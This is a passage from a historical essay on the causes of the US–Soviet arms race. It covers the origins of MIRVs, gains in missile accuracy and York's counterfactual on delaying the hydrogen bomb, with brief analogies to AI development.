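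These figures refute an automatic spiral, but they do not show that k was zero. They start near the top of the build-up that followed the Korean War, and in Richardson's equations a country that has more arms than the level it would settle at will cut them even while reacting to its rival. In the example above, a country with 200 facing a rival with 100 would at first cut 30 a year. Some measures also rose. The number of American offensive warheads grew by about half between 1958–60 and 1972, although their average explosive power fell by more than three quarters.

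Wohlstetter's own account also includes a clear American reaction to the Soviet Union. He says that the United States moved from dropping bombs to firing missiles mainly because Soviet air defences had improved, and this change was a large part of why total explosive energy fell. Soviet actions therefore changed the kind of weapons Americans had while American spending declined, a reaction that a test based only on budgets would have missed.

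The best-known reply came in 1975 from Paul C. Warnke, a former defence official under President Lyndon Johnson. According to *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy*, by his grandson Paul S. Warnke (2019), the elder Warnke did not dispute Wohlstetter's figures but argued that the whole competition was futile. He compared the two countries to "apes on a treadmill". In his view, each had copied the other's missile defences and then its multiple-warhead missiles. He proposed that the United States suspend many of its new weapons programmes and take further steps if the Soviet Union responded by freezing its build-up.

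In Richardson's terms, the proposal was a test of whether the Soviet k was greater than zero. Wohlstetter could have replied that this had already been tested, since American budgets had fallen for more than a decade while Soviet forces grew. But that period was a poor test, because the Soviet Union began the 1960s well behind and could have been reacting strongly to an American arsenal that was still larger than its own.

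### Is the technology itself under control?

Wohlstetter objected just as strongly to the idea that a state must deploy whatever its engineers can build. The United States started work on a nuclear-powered aircraft in 1951 and cancelled it ten years later. It gave up the XB-70 bomber in 1967, after nine years, and the Navajo missile after three. He concluded that "we are not slaves to technique". He also thought that new technology had often reduced spending, because a better weapon can do the same job in smaller numbers.

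The cancellations are strong evidence against an imperative to deploy, but weaker evidence against Buzan's claim, which is mainly about where the options for new weapons come from. Wohlstetter himself says that the Americans and the Russians developed rockets and fusion weapons "in good part independently". An American decision not to buy a particular bomber could not stop Soviet engineers from learning how to build rockets.

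In *The Technological Imperative in Strategic Thought*, a review of Buzan's textbook, Judith Reppy (1990) criticised his account of technology more directly. She read him as arguing that nobody can stop technology from spreading from civilian industry into weapons, so states cannot escape a situation in which each one's attempts to protect itself make the others less safe. Her reply, which applies the social shaping view to weapons, was that new technology results from social and political choices, so politics can control it.

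Reppy is right that people make the choices, but it also matters how many of them would have to agree to stop a technology. One government can cancel a nuclear-powered aircraft, because no airline wants one. Better electronics come from thousands of decisions by companies in many countries, and a government that wanted to stop them would need other governments to join in. Her argument is therefore most convincing for expensive weapons with a single buyer, and much less convincing for knowledge that civilian industry also wants. AI is mostly like electronics, although the largest training runs are now so expensive that only a few companies can pay for them.

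Buzan moved away from determinism when he rewrote the textbook with Eric Herring as *The Arms Dynamic in World Politics* (1998). Andrew Ross, reviewing it in the American Political Science Review, said it tried to avoid the technological determinism evident in the old book. Buzan and Herring argue that the arms dynamic strongly shapes the context in which states act and the options they have, without directly determining what happens. Their view is more plausible but harder to test, because almost any outcome is compatible with it. For AI, the useful part of the older claim is the more specific idea that civilian progress would continue to create military options if the rivalry ended.

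### Who benefits from each explanation

Buzan warned that each model serves someone's political interests. The action-reaction model is the most flexible because both sides of a debate can use it. A government that wants a new missile can say that the enemy has forced it to act, while opponents of the missile can say that building it will provoke the enemy. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, complains that critics of American weapons almost always call them both unnecessary and the trigger for the other side's arming, and so blame the United States for the race.

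The domestic structure explanation appeals to people who distrust the arms industry and the armed services. If the cause is at home, a country can deal with it without waiting for an agreement with the enemy. The technological imperative is a convenient explanation for anyone who wants to keep building weapons, because if a weapon is coming anyway, nobody is to blame for building it. It also appeals to some of technology's harshest critics, who also believe technology is out of control but think that is bad.

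Wohlstetter called theories of the arms race "blunt instruments in weapons debate", but his own articles were useful in that debate too. According to the younger Warnke, they were partly an attempt to undermine the 1972 arms agreement with the Soviet Union and President Nixon's policy of easing tensions, and they strengthened the case for new American missiles. That does not make Wohlstetter's count of 51 predictions wrong. But a model's popularity is not evidence for it when the people repeating it have budgets to defend or cut. The histories of particular weapons are better evidence.

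## Weapons that began in the laboratory: multiple warheads and missile accuracy

In the 1960s American engineers worked out how to attack several places with one long-range missile. Earlier missiles carried a single nuclear warhead inside a reentry vehicle, the cone that protects it from heat as it falls back through the atmosphere. A missile with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several of these cones on a bus, a small platform with its own engine and guidance. Above the atmosphere the bus steers onto the path to one target, releases a warhead, and adjusts its course for the next. The Minuteman III was the first American missile to carry MIRVs. According to Brendan Green and Austin Long in the Stimson Center's *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs*, it carried three warheads of 170 kilotons each, while earlier land-based missiles had carried one of 1.2 megatons.

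An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system defends against such attacks by tracking the incoming warheads with radar and trying to destroy them with interceptor missiles. The defender needs at least one interceptor for each warhead, so an attacker who can add warheads cheaply can exhaust the defence. American engineers had proposed multiple warheads several years before Moscow had any interceptors. MIRV therefore does not fit neatly into an action-reaction explanation, in which the United States multiplied its warheads to get through the defence that the Soviet Union began to build around Moscow in the 1960s.

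### From idea to missile

Ruchonnet (1976), in *MIRV*, a formerly secret history from the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, traces the idea of multiple warheads to 1957, when engineers at the aircraft company Convair considered putting several on the Atlas missile. Early in 1958 a Pentagon committee listed multiple warheads among the ways to get past a missile defence, most of which relied on confusing its radars. In 1959 the Navy chose a simple version for its Polaris submarines, called multiple reentry vehicles (MRVs), in which a missile's warheads fall in a fixed pattern around a single target.

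Aiming each warhead separately was harder, and some of the technology came from the space programme. In April 1960 an American rocket stage called Able-Star released several satellites from a single platform. By 1962 scientists were widely discussing how to do something similar with warheads.

The Air Force was slow to accept MIRV. An influential group of its officers wanted large warheads and more missiles to carry them, and they correctly foresaw that the Pentagon would treat MIRV as a substitute for the extra missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had capped the number of missiles because of their cost, so any increase in firepower had to come from what each missile carried. The cap made MIRV more attractive, much as the shortage of chips has pushed Chinese AI developers towards efficiency.

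In the second half of 1964 the Pentagon decided to develop MIRVs for Minuteman and for the Navy's next missile, Poseidon. The formal go-ahead for Minuteman came in April 1965. The existing Minuteman then turned out to be too small, and Ruchonnet thinks the real design work began only in 1966, after the decision to enlarge its third stage. Minuteman III entered service in June 1970 and Poseidon in 1971. The Soviet Union deployed its first land-based MIRVs in about 1975 and its first submarine-based ones in 1978.

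### York's two teams of Americans

The physicist Herbert York knew the early part of this history first-hand, as the first director of Livermore and then as the Pentagon's first director of defence research and engineering. Two months before Minuteman III entered service, he explained the origins of MIRV to a Senate subcommittee. His testimony, *Herbert York's statement to Subcommittee on Arms Control, under Senate Foreign Relations* (1970), begins in 1955, when the Army asked Bell Telephone Laboratories whether one missile could hit another. Bell's engineers thought it could, and work on an ABM system called Nike Zeus began late in 1956.

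The Pentagon committee of 1958 then pointed out how an attacker might defeat such a system. At first the designers of American missiles took little notice. By 1960, progress on Nike Zeus and signs of a large Soviet effort had changed their minds, and they began looking for ways to get through missile defences. The defence designers, who were also American, improved their system in response, which gave the missile designers a new problem.

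York gave three reasons why the engineers moved from scattering warheads to aiming each one separately. Separate aiming gave the attacker more flexibility and made the defender's job harder. It was also more complicated and expensive, which gave the engineers a better way of "displaying their technological virtuosity". He denied that Soviet provocation or careful military analysis had been the main cause.

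Ruchonnet's history supports York on an important detail. In 1961 the President's Science Advisory Committee noted that Americans had no conclusive intelligence about Soviet missile defences, so they had judged the vulnerability of their own missiles by what Nike Zeus could do. American designers were preparing to defeat an American system because they expected the Soviet Union to build something like it, and the Pentagon paid them for the same reason. Without fear of the Soviet Union, the contest between the two teams would probably have ended for lack of money, however much the engineers enjoyed it.

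In York's account, rivalry between states took over in the mid-1960s. By 1965 Soviet defences had advanced far enough that the United States decided to deploy MIRVs. The Soviet Union had about 70 interceptors, all around Moscow, and the United States responded by adding about 5,000 warheads, far more than the interceptors could have stopped. The Soviet Union then began testing a three-warhead payload on its largest missile, the SS-9. American officials feared that it could destroy Minuteman missiles in their silos, and they used this to justify a new ABM system, Safeguard. York concluded that the arms race had made a full turn, from Soviet ABM to American MIRV to Soviet MIRV to American ABM.

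York urged the senators to stop both technologies before it was too late. But *The Origins of MIRV*, his 1973 report for the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, concluded that an administrative decision to stop MIRV earlier would probably have failed. Several military requirements had led to several lines of development, and people and ideas had moved between them. One of these lines was Transtage, an upper rocket stage that launched multiple satellites and had nothing to do with weapons. If officials had blocked one programme, the work would have continued along "alternative but unpredictable paths". York thought the result would have been much the same, with MIRVs on land-based missiles in the early 1970s.

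### Leitenberg's reply

The arms control researcher Milton Leitenberg called this conclusion "essentially misleading" in *The Origin of MIRV*, a case study from the 1980s. He read York's argument as a classic statement of the technological imperative in a stronger sense than Buzan's, in which the ability to build a weapon guarantees its deployment. Drawing on detailed histories by the political scientists Ted Greenwood, Ronald Tammen and Harvey Sapolsky, he argued that officials had wanted MIRV for reasons they could state.

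The United States developed MIRV mainly because it had more targets than missiles. John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, told the Senate in 1968 that planners had discovered this in 1961–62, while deciding where to aim the Minuteman II force. Splitting each missile's payload would let them cover the same targets with fewer missiles, and they found only later that the idea worked equally well against an ABM system. In 1969 Melvin Laird, President Nixon's defence secretary, said the government had funded MIRV research before it knew about the Moscow defences. Tammen dates the Minuteman concept to 1962–63 and describes it as a cheap way to cover more targets.

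The order of these events is weaker evidence than Leitenberg claims when he treats it as very strong evidence that missile defence was not the main motive. American planners had worried about a Soviet defence since the late 1950s, and Soviet officials announced in 1961 that they had intercepted a warhead. Spending on MIRV before the discovery of the Moscow system could therefore still have been meant to beat a defence that planners expected. Buzan's point about long development times applies here.

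Officials also changed their explanations to suit the occasion. In 1969 Foster told a House committee that MIRV was a hedge against Soviet defences. James Schlesinger, a later defence secretary, said in 1974 that the United States would not deploy it if the Soviet Union had no ABM system. Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, reviewed the debates and concluded that advocates had offered many reasons to see which would work best. So Laird's statement and Foster's earlier one are useful mainly for their dates. Laird had a motive to say that MIRV did not depend on the Moscow defences, because a weapon that did would have been natural to give up in negotiations.

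Sapolsky's history of the Navy programme is better evidence, because it traces how a requirement changed. In November 1963 the Navy's missile office began planning a successor to Polaris that could reach defended cities. The following summer an Air Force contractor proposed MIRVs. In November 1964 the Pentagon ordered the office to include them, along with better guidance, so the missile could potentially also destroy hardened targets such as missile silos. Few people in the programme understood how far its purpose had changed. A company supplied the idea, and officials in Washington found a use for it that the missile's designers had not asked for.

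McNamara had two uses of his own for MIRV. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted an ABM system, and MIRV helped him argue that an enemy could always overwhelm one. They also wanted more missiles, and MIRV let him refuse while still covering more targets. According to a footnote by Leitenberg, the Joint Chiefs at first preferred a single large warhead, and civilian officials reportedly had to teach them the advantages of several small ones. The footnote corrects the physicist Richard Garwin, who has said roughly that the military simply wanted more warheads.

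Leitenberg's broader objection is that York treated developing a weapon and deploying it as one decision, though engineers can develop something that nobody then deploys. Transtage made it easier to argue that MIRV would work, but the technology would not have become a weapon without the demand for more warheads. In Leitenberg's words, "Technology supplies the means, not the reasons." His example is the Soviet Union, whose early Venus probes separated from a craft already in orbit. It had at least a rudimentary version of the technology in the early 1960s but did not deploy MIRVs for over a decade.

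The Venus example is less convincing than it sounds, because releasing a probe is much easier than delivering several warheads accurately. The Soviet missiles that eventually carried MIRVs belonged to the first generation with digital computers on board, so Soviet engineers may have lacked the means to build MIRVs earlier, as well as a reason to. A better example comes from the United States, where the Navy and the Air Force had access to the same technology but decided to use it four years apart. The Navy adopted MRVs for Polaris in 1959. The Air Force adopted them for Minuteman only in 1963, largely because of the officers who wanted big warheads, and the decision to use MIRVs replaced that plan before much work had been done.

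York and Leitenberg also agree more than they appear to. York wrote that there were several reasons for the technology, and that more than one of them would have been enough on its own. Ruchonnet came to the same view in 1976, though he worked for a laboratory that designed warheads and so might have been expected to find MIRV well justified. He asked whether the United States would have adopted MIRV only to penetrate defences, and whether it would have done so only to gain warheads, and answered "probably yes" to both. MIRV therefore had several causes that could substitute for one another.

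However, all the military reasons depended on having an enemy with targets to hit and defences to overcome. An end to the Cold War could have removed those reasons, which no Pentagon official could have done. SIPRI's summary of York's report comes close to saying this when it describes MIRV as so closely woven into the arms race that controlling it might require slowing the whole race. York's thesis therefore provides little support for technical momentum, though people often cite it as evidence for that view. It shows how hard it was for one official to stop a programme when the rivalry kept creating new reasons for it.

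### After the treaty

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, which limited each to a token missile defence. If MIRVs were only a way to get through defences, the treaty removed the need for them. But Garwin recalled that "we did not really consider giving them up". In 1974 Schlesinger argued that the ability to get through defences would discourage the Soviet Union from breaking the treaty. He described MIRVs as research and development, although missiles carrying them had been in service for nearly four years.

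Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), examines why the Nixon administration did not seek a ban on MIRVs. An official advisory committee had told the administration that each side could monitor a ban on flight tests without inspecting the other's territory, so the reason was not that a ban would have been impossible to check. Krepon thinks the two governments carefully avoided an agreement. The American negotiator Gerard Smith described their offers. The United States proposed to ban deployment but to keep producing MIRVs, which it had already tested. The Soviet Union proposed to ban production and deployment but to allow testing, which it still needed.

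Domestic politics mattered, because Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger expected a fight with the Pentagon and Congress if they gave MIRVs up. Krepon doesn't think this was decisive, since they were willing to anger the same people by opening relations with China. He gives more weight to the Soviet missile programme, which was producing 200 to 300 new missiles a year during the talks, and to the American wish to target Soviet weapons as well as cities. MIRVs were the cheapest way to keep up. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". Krepon rejects this and says everyone involved knew what would happen.

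In his judgment, technology explains when MIRVs arrived but not why the superpowers built more than 10,000 warheads each. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* argues that the superpowers would probably have adopted MIRVs anyway, and that the arms talks of the late 1960s hastened their adoption by limiting missiles but not warheads. The talks may have affected how many warheads each side deployed, but they could not have affected the American decision to develop MIRVs, which came several years earlier.

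The later history is a better test, because the pressure from rival states fell and then rose. After the Cold War the United States reduced its land-based Minuteman missiles from three warheads each to one, although it kept multiple warheads on its submarine-launched missiles. The technology stayed the same during this reduction, but rivalry was not the only thing that changed, because treaties and cost also helped to bring the number down. Now New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian deployments, has expired and China is expanding its forces, and CSIS's *The Case for Re-MIRVing America's ICBMs* argues for putting the extra warheads back.

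### How missiles became accurate

MIRVs made accuracy more valuable, because their smaller warheads had to land closer to their targets. York told the senators that a warhead three times as accurate could have a twenty-fifth of the explosive power and still be as likely to destroy a silo. One 4.6 times as accurate would need only a hundredth. The distance at which an explosion produces a given pressure grows only with the cube root of its power, and the cube roots of 25 and 100 are about 2.9 and 4.6.

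Several small warheads can also make up for one another's errors. Leitenberg cites Desmond Ball's calculation that a 50-kiloton warhead with a typical error of an eighth of a mile has about a 62% chance of destroying a moderately strong silo. If the errors are independent, the chance that three such warheads all fail is 0.38 × 0.38 × 0.38, or about 5%, so together they have about a 95% chance of destroying the silo.

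York then told the senators how missile accuracy had improved. In 1944 the German V-2 missed by about four miles at a range of 200 miles. Ten years later, when the United States decided to build an intercontinental missile, planners thought an error of five miles at a range of 5,000 miles was both possible and sufficient. By 1970 the figure in public debate was a quarter of a mile at the same range. York divided the error by the range and found a twentyfold improvement in each period, or 400-fold in about 25 years. That is an average improvement of 27% a year.

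This figure may suggest that missile accuracy improved by itself because York measured error relative to range. Between 1944 and 1954 the error grew slightly, from four miles to five, and the whole gain came from longer range. A silo's survival depends on how far away the warhead lands, not on how far it has travelled. Measured by miss distance, accuracy improved 16-fold over the whole period. The 1954 number was also a planner's estimate of what would be good enough, while the others described missiles that existed.

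Still, York's forecast was good. He said that any cautious Soviet planner would have to expect American missiles to become two to four times more accurate in a relatively short time. According to Green and Long, a new guidance system doubled the accuracy of Minuteman III in the 1970s, and the MX missile of 1986 roughly doubled it again.

In *Inventing Accuracy*, a study of missile guidance through several generations of weapons, MacKenzie denies that greater accuracy was a natural or inevitable result of technological change. He describes a world that is "neither awesome nor unstoppable", in which particular organisations expected missiles to become more accurate and paid for the work. He describes technological trends in general as self-fulfilling prophecies of this kind. On this view, York's forecast came true partly because the organisations able to fulfil it believed something similar.

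The differences between the armed services support MacKenzie. Air Force doctrine required the ability to destroy hardened targets, and Green and Long attribute a fivefold gain in the Minuteman II's accuracy to the Air Force's preferences. Parts of the Navy opposed more emphasis on such targets. Congress also intervened. In April 1969 Laird asked for money to make Poseidon significantly more accurate, but he withdrew the request that year under Senate pressure. He asked again in the next budget, and Congress removed the money. Work on a guidance system that took bearings from the stars began in 1968 and ended in 1970.

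These refusals delayed the Navy's improvements but did not prevent them. Schlesinger started new accuracy programmes in 1973, and by the early 1980s the Navy's Trident I missile was about as accurate as the improved Minuteman III. The work resumed because a defence secretary restarted it, and he had to ask for the money, although a reader inclined towards York could say that the technology had advanced by another route after Congress blocked one.

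Green and Long argue that successive administrations kept seeking greater accuracy because American leaders believed the nuclear balance affected how the Soviet Union and America's own allies behaved, even when neither side could hope to win a nuclear war. In their account, the pressure came from abroad, and domestic opposition more often slowed the pursuit of accuracy than hastened it. Their evidence is from the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations, so it bears much more on how the trend continued after 1969 than on how it began. For those years, though, MacKenzie's institutions and the rivalry between states look like parts of one explanation, in which the institutions developed the technology and presidents funded it because of the rivalry.

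### Who starts and who approves

Evangelista's *How technology fuels the arms race* compares the origins of new weapons in the United States and the Soviet Union. In the United States, innovations began with scientists and engineers in government laboratories and private companies, who then looked for support among officers and officials. The Soviet research system was centralised, hierarchical and secretive, which discouraged invention. But once leaders had decided on a weapon, often in response to an American innovation, the system allowed them to concentrate resources on it and produce it in large numbers.

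The idea for MIRV came from Convair and other contractors and laboratories, and Greenwood counted five separate groups that invented it at about the same time. The Soviet Union deployed MIRVs about five years after the United States did. According to South Asian Voices' *The Impact of MIRVs and Counterforce Targeting on the U.S.-Soviet Strategic Relationship*, the Russian analysts Alexei Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin think the American decision forced the Soviet Union to intensify its own work to keep up.

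Other weapons fit this pattern less well. The Soviet Union was first to test an intercontinental missile and first to deploy an ABM system. To make its missiles more accurate, it had to develop its own nose-cone materials and its own satellites to map the Earth's gravity, even if it bought some of the machinery abroad. In the late 1970s its progress surprised American intelligence. York allowed for such cases in his 1970 book *Race to Oblivion*, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Wisdom of Herb York*, writing that when the Soviet Union did go first, the United States usually reacted so strongly that it was soon far ahead.

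Solly Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, thought scientists had far too much influence. In extracts from a book published as *Britain and the bomb* (1981), he wrote that scientists in defence departments and the arms industry "are not apostles of peace" and that politicians would have to take charge of them. In 1961 he observed that no "military genius or experience" went into conceiving intercontinental missiles. He proposed ending all research on new nuclear warheads, new delivery systems and missile defences. He believed the research itself made each side suspicious, whether or not it produced a useful weapon.

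York's account of engineers showing off to one another supports this charge. So does Morgan's master's thesis, *Factors promoting weapons research in cold war America* (2000), which argues that scientists' "insatiable drive to innovate" was the main force behind MIRV and that the Cold War supplied the money. Greenwood had concluded that technology, bureaucracy and political leaders were all necessary to the explanation. Morgan criticises Greenwood for treating MIRV as a separate event with its own causes, when it was one project among many in a research system that was always producing new weapons. Her point explains well why so many people had the idea, but not why the Pentagon bought this weapon and turned down others.

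Around 1960 the government refused to fund the deployment of Nike Zeus, and a later design for Minuteman with seven very small warheads, the Mark 18, never got beyond study. Zuckerman partly blamed politicians, whom he accused of hiding behind experts who favoured the harder line. For MIRV, that seems closer to the truth than the idea that scientists imposed it on politicians, since McNamara knew what he wanted it for.

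Political approval can become so routine that it hardly restrains anyone. In the Stimson Center's collection, Rajesh Basrur and Jaganath Sankaran expected India to acquire MIRVs because of technological momentum and because its politicians defer to the scientists and officials who run defence research. They still thought China's growing arsenal was the main external reason.

In the American cases, the idea could have come from many places, so stopping any one laboratory would have achieved little. Approval came from a few people in Washington, because only a government buys nuclear missiles. A defence secretary could delay a weapon by years by refusing it, as Congress did with Poseidon's accuracy. A frontier AI company, by contrast, can usually approve the release of a new model itself and sell it to millions of customers, none of whom can refuse it for everyone else as McNamara could.

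## The hydrogen bomb and what American restraint would have changed

In October 1949 a committee of leading scientists advised the American government not to build a hydrogen bomb. President Truman ordered work on it anyway, and the United States exploded the first one in November 1952. Herbert York, whose account of MIRV people often cite, later asked what would have happened if Truman had taken the advice. His answer includes dates, so others can check his steps.

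### Truman's decision

An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atoms, a process called fission. A hydrogen bomb also fuses light atoms, and its power has no natural limit because designers can keep adding fuel. American physicists began thinking about such a weapon, which they called the Super, in 1942. Edward Teller pressed for it at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, but it never had high priority, and the work had produced no practical result by the time the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

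That test should not have been a surprise. York explains in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that at the end of the war most American atomic scientists had estimated that the Soviet Union would need four or five years to build an atomic bomb. It took four years and six weeks. But many officials had forgotten the estimate or never heard it, and relations with Moscow were already bad. Within weeks Teller, the physicist Ernest Lawrence, Senator Brien McMahon and Lewis Strauss were campaigning for a crash programme. Strauss was a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body responsible for making nuclear weapons.

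The Commission consulted its scientific advisers, who met on 29 and 30 October under J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos. They gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of producing the Super within five years. They wanted more and better fission bombs, and they supported a test of the "booster", in which a little fusion fuel makes a fission bomb more efficient. But they opposed the Super because using it would mean killing civilians in vast numbers, and because the United States already had enough fission bombs to retaliate against any attack. Six of the eight members present wanted to renounce it unconditionally. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite all countries to join a pledge against it, and thought the United States could detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

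The commissioners sided with the advisers by three votes to two, but Truman did not. On 31 January 1950 he met the three officials he had asked for a recommendation. McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that the meeting lasted seven minutes. In his account, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?", everyone nodded, and Truman said there was no choice. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

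Nobody yet knew how to build the bomb. Teller planned to use a fission bomb to ignite a long cylinder of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. In 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his colleagues calculated that this would need enormous amounts of tritium, a scarcer form, and that the burning would probably die out. Early in 1951 Ulam proposed using a fission explosion to compress the fuel, and Teller proposed using the radiation from the explosion to do it. The United States tested this Teller-Ulam design on 1 November 1952 in a shot called Mike. The explosion released as much energy as 10 million tons of TNT (10 megatons), roughly 1,000 times as much as the first atomic bombs.

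In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of about 400 kilotons that got part of its energy from fusion. It was less powerful than King, a 500-kiloton American fission bomb tested in November 1952, and designers could not scale it up to megatons. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb comparable to the American hydrogen bombs in November 1955. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) therefore puts the gap between corresponding designs at three years, not the often-quoted ten months.

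### Laboratory enthusiasm and fear of the Soviet Union

Scientists proposed the Super, and Bundy traces the first pressure for it to scientific enthusiasts and their political allies. The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave their formal opinion only on 23 November. Robert LeBaron, who chaired the committee that linked the Pentagon to the Commission, admitted that military analysts had not worked out how they would use the weapon, but added that people always thought of uses for a weapon once it existed. David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, wrote in his diary of scientists at Los Alamos and Berkeley "drooling with the prospect".

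Supporters of the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super, had been making their case for years without getting a crash programme. The physics had not improved by the autumn of 1949, but the Soviet Union had just tested an atomic bomb. Galison and Bernstein (1989) also show in *In Any Light* that few of the scientists held a consistent position. Oppenheimer and another adviser, the Harvard president James Conant, supported slow work on the Super from early 1947 until September 1949, and turned against it once others demanded a crash programme. Fermi changed his mind at least three times between the war and October 1949. If scientific enthusiasm had been the main cause, the decision should not have come just as several of the most influential scientists lost theirs.

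Fear of the Soviet Union better explains both the timing and the outcome. The Joint Chiefs said it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon alone, and Truman told his staff that their position made good sense. The fear also created political pressure at home. McMahon hinted to the White House that Congress might react badly to a refusal. Bundy thinks no president could have escaped severe political damage if the United States had held back and the Soviet Union had then appeared to make a breakthrough.

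Laboratory pressure had more effect on what followed Truman's decision. Teller quarrelled with Los Alamos over the pace of the work and wanted to test Mike four to six months earlier, which the physicist Hans Bethe said was not feasible. Teller also lobbied successfully for a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, which opened in 1952 to compete with Los Alamos. Livermore came too late to have caused Truman's decision, but it gave the United States another permanent group whose job was to think of new weapons. Arms Control Wonk's *The Advisors* (2011) quotes York's later view that "technological exuberance" had made the arms race faster than American security required. *Super Bomb* (Young and Schilling, 2019) presents the bomb's development as a conflict between organisations, and the contest between the two laboratories fits that description well.

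### York's alternative histories

York imagined that Truman declined to develop the Super and that the Soviet Union ignored his example. He assumed that the United States would still have improved its fission bombs, as the advisers wanted, and tested King by November 1952. In August 1953 the Soviet Union would have tested its partly thermonuclear bomb, as it actually did. American scientists would have recognised from the debris that the bomb used fusion, and Washington would have started a crash programme.

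The American programme took about 32 months to get from the all-out order of March 1950 to the Mike test. At the same pace, a programme started in August 1953 would have reached a test in April 1956. York thought the work would probably have gone faster, because theoretical studies would have continued in the meantime, the 1951 booster test would have produced data on fusion, and computers were much better by 1953. He therefore estimated that the American test would have come between September 1955 and April 1956.

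In his "worst plausible" case, the Soviet test came in November 1955, as it really did. In his "most probable" case, it came in 1957 or 1958, because Soviet scientists would not have learned from Mike that a much better design existed.

| | First American test of a large hydrogen bomb | First Soviet test of one |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| Worst plausible case | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |
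| Most probable case | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |

York concluded that American restraint would have been safe. Even in the worst plausible case, the two countries would have been roughly level, and a few months' lead would have meant little because turning a tested prototype into a large stock of weapons usually takes several years. Wellerstein (2012) adds in *What If Truman Hadn't Ordered the H-bomb Crash Program?* that the United States had 3,057 fission weapons in 1955 and the Soviet Union had 200.

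York was writing about risk, but his dates also imply how long American restraint would have delayed the hydrogen bomb. In both of his cases the world's first large hydrogen bomb comes about three years later, although only the United States holds back. In the most probable case the Soviet bomb also comes one to three years later. York thought the extra time might have been useful because Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev, who were both more interested in arms agreements than their predecessors, would have been in power by then. He put the chance that it would have helped at much less than even.

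Teller wrote to Fermi in 1945 that if the hydrogen bomb was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it", though he accepted that people could delay it "by some years". York's dates are consistent with that, so the two disagreed less about how long restraint could delay the bomb than about whether a delay of a few years was worthwhile.

### What the Soviet Union learned from American tests

York's most probable case depends on the Mike test having helped the Soviet programme. The test might have helped simply by showing that such a bomb could work, but York also thought its radioactive fallout may have contained clues to the design.

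*The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews 1990) develops the fallout theory. Strong compression exposes heavy atoms to a high density of neutrons, which turns some of the atoms into elements that do not occur in nature. American scientists discovered two new elements, einsteinium and fermium, in Mike's debris. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that competent Soviet scientists could have inferred compression from such evidence, and that he would expect them to need about three years to understand it and build a bomb. He also said that British scientists had learned the principle from debris that the Americans had given them from the 1955 Soviet test.

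Some Americans saw the danger in advance. Vannevar Bush, who had directed wartime research, urged the secretary of state to postpone the Mike test. In August 1952 the U.S. Air Force's *Detection and Identification of IVY (Mike)* examined whether anyone could identify the weapon from debris collected far away.

Soviet records make it doubtful that the fallout revealed the design. *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands*, a top-secret report by Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues (1955), describes the first systematic Soviet study of fallout, made only in March–June 1954. Soviet aircraft had caught some of Mike's debris in March 1953, but it was faint after several months in the atmosphere. The scientists established that the American bombs of 1954 were thermonuclear, and judged them similar to the Soviet bomb of August 1953, which used a different and more limited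 design. De Geer (1991) argues in *The radioactive signature of the hydrogen bomb* that signs of intense neutron exposure would not have been enough to reveal the Teller-Ulam idea in any case.

The Soviet designers found their version of the idea in the spring of 1954. They had been working on a cylinder like Teller's and on a layered bomb designed by the physicist Andrei Sakharov, which they tested in August 1953. By January 1954 they knew that the cylinder did not work and that they could not improve the layered bomb much further, so they returned to the possibility of compressing the fuel with an atomic explosion. In Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, the historian Gennady Gorelik sets out three explanations of what happened next.

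Klaus Fuchs was a physicist who spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos. Hirsch and Mathews thought that what he knew about the hydrogen bomb was worse than worthless. But German Goncharov, a Soviet weapons designer turned historian, found in *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction in the Soviet Union* (1996) that Fuchs had proposed compressing fusion fuel with radiation in 1946, as part of a plan for igniting Teller's cylinder. Fuchs passed this on to the Soviets in 1948, but Yakov Zeldovich, who led their work on the cylinder, did not see its importance. Goncharov thinks the Soviet designers returned to Fuchs's report in 1954, after an American test of 15 megatons, about 40 times the power of their own bomb.

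Thomas Reed, an American weapons designer turned historian, suspects that another spy passed on the idea in 1954, but nobody has produced documents to support this. Gorelik thinks Sakharov worked it out himself, since he was working on the same problem as Teller with similar knowledge.

American success matters in two of these explanations. A spy could steal the idea only if someone already had it, and in Goncharov's account, American success gave the Soviet designers a reason to reread an old report. Gorelik objects that there is no evidence anyone in the Soviet project recognised the 40-fold gap in 1954. But Kurchatov and colleagues cite an estimate of 17 megatons for an American bomb, which they used to plan their sampling flights that year. They wondered whether the estimate was too high, because the aircraft had collected much less radioactivity than expected.

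Soviet scientists therefore had less clear evidence that a huge bomb was possible than York supposed. After Mike they spent nine more months finishing the layered bomb, and by Gorelik's account they changed approach because their own designs could not be improved further. Without Mike the Soviet test might still have come later, but perhaps by less than the one to three years York estimated.

### Whether Stalin would have held back

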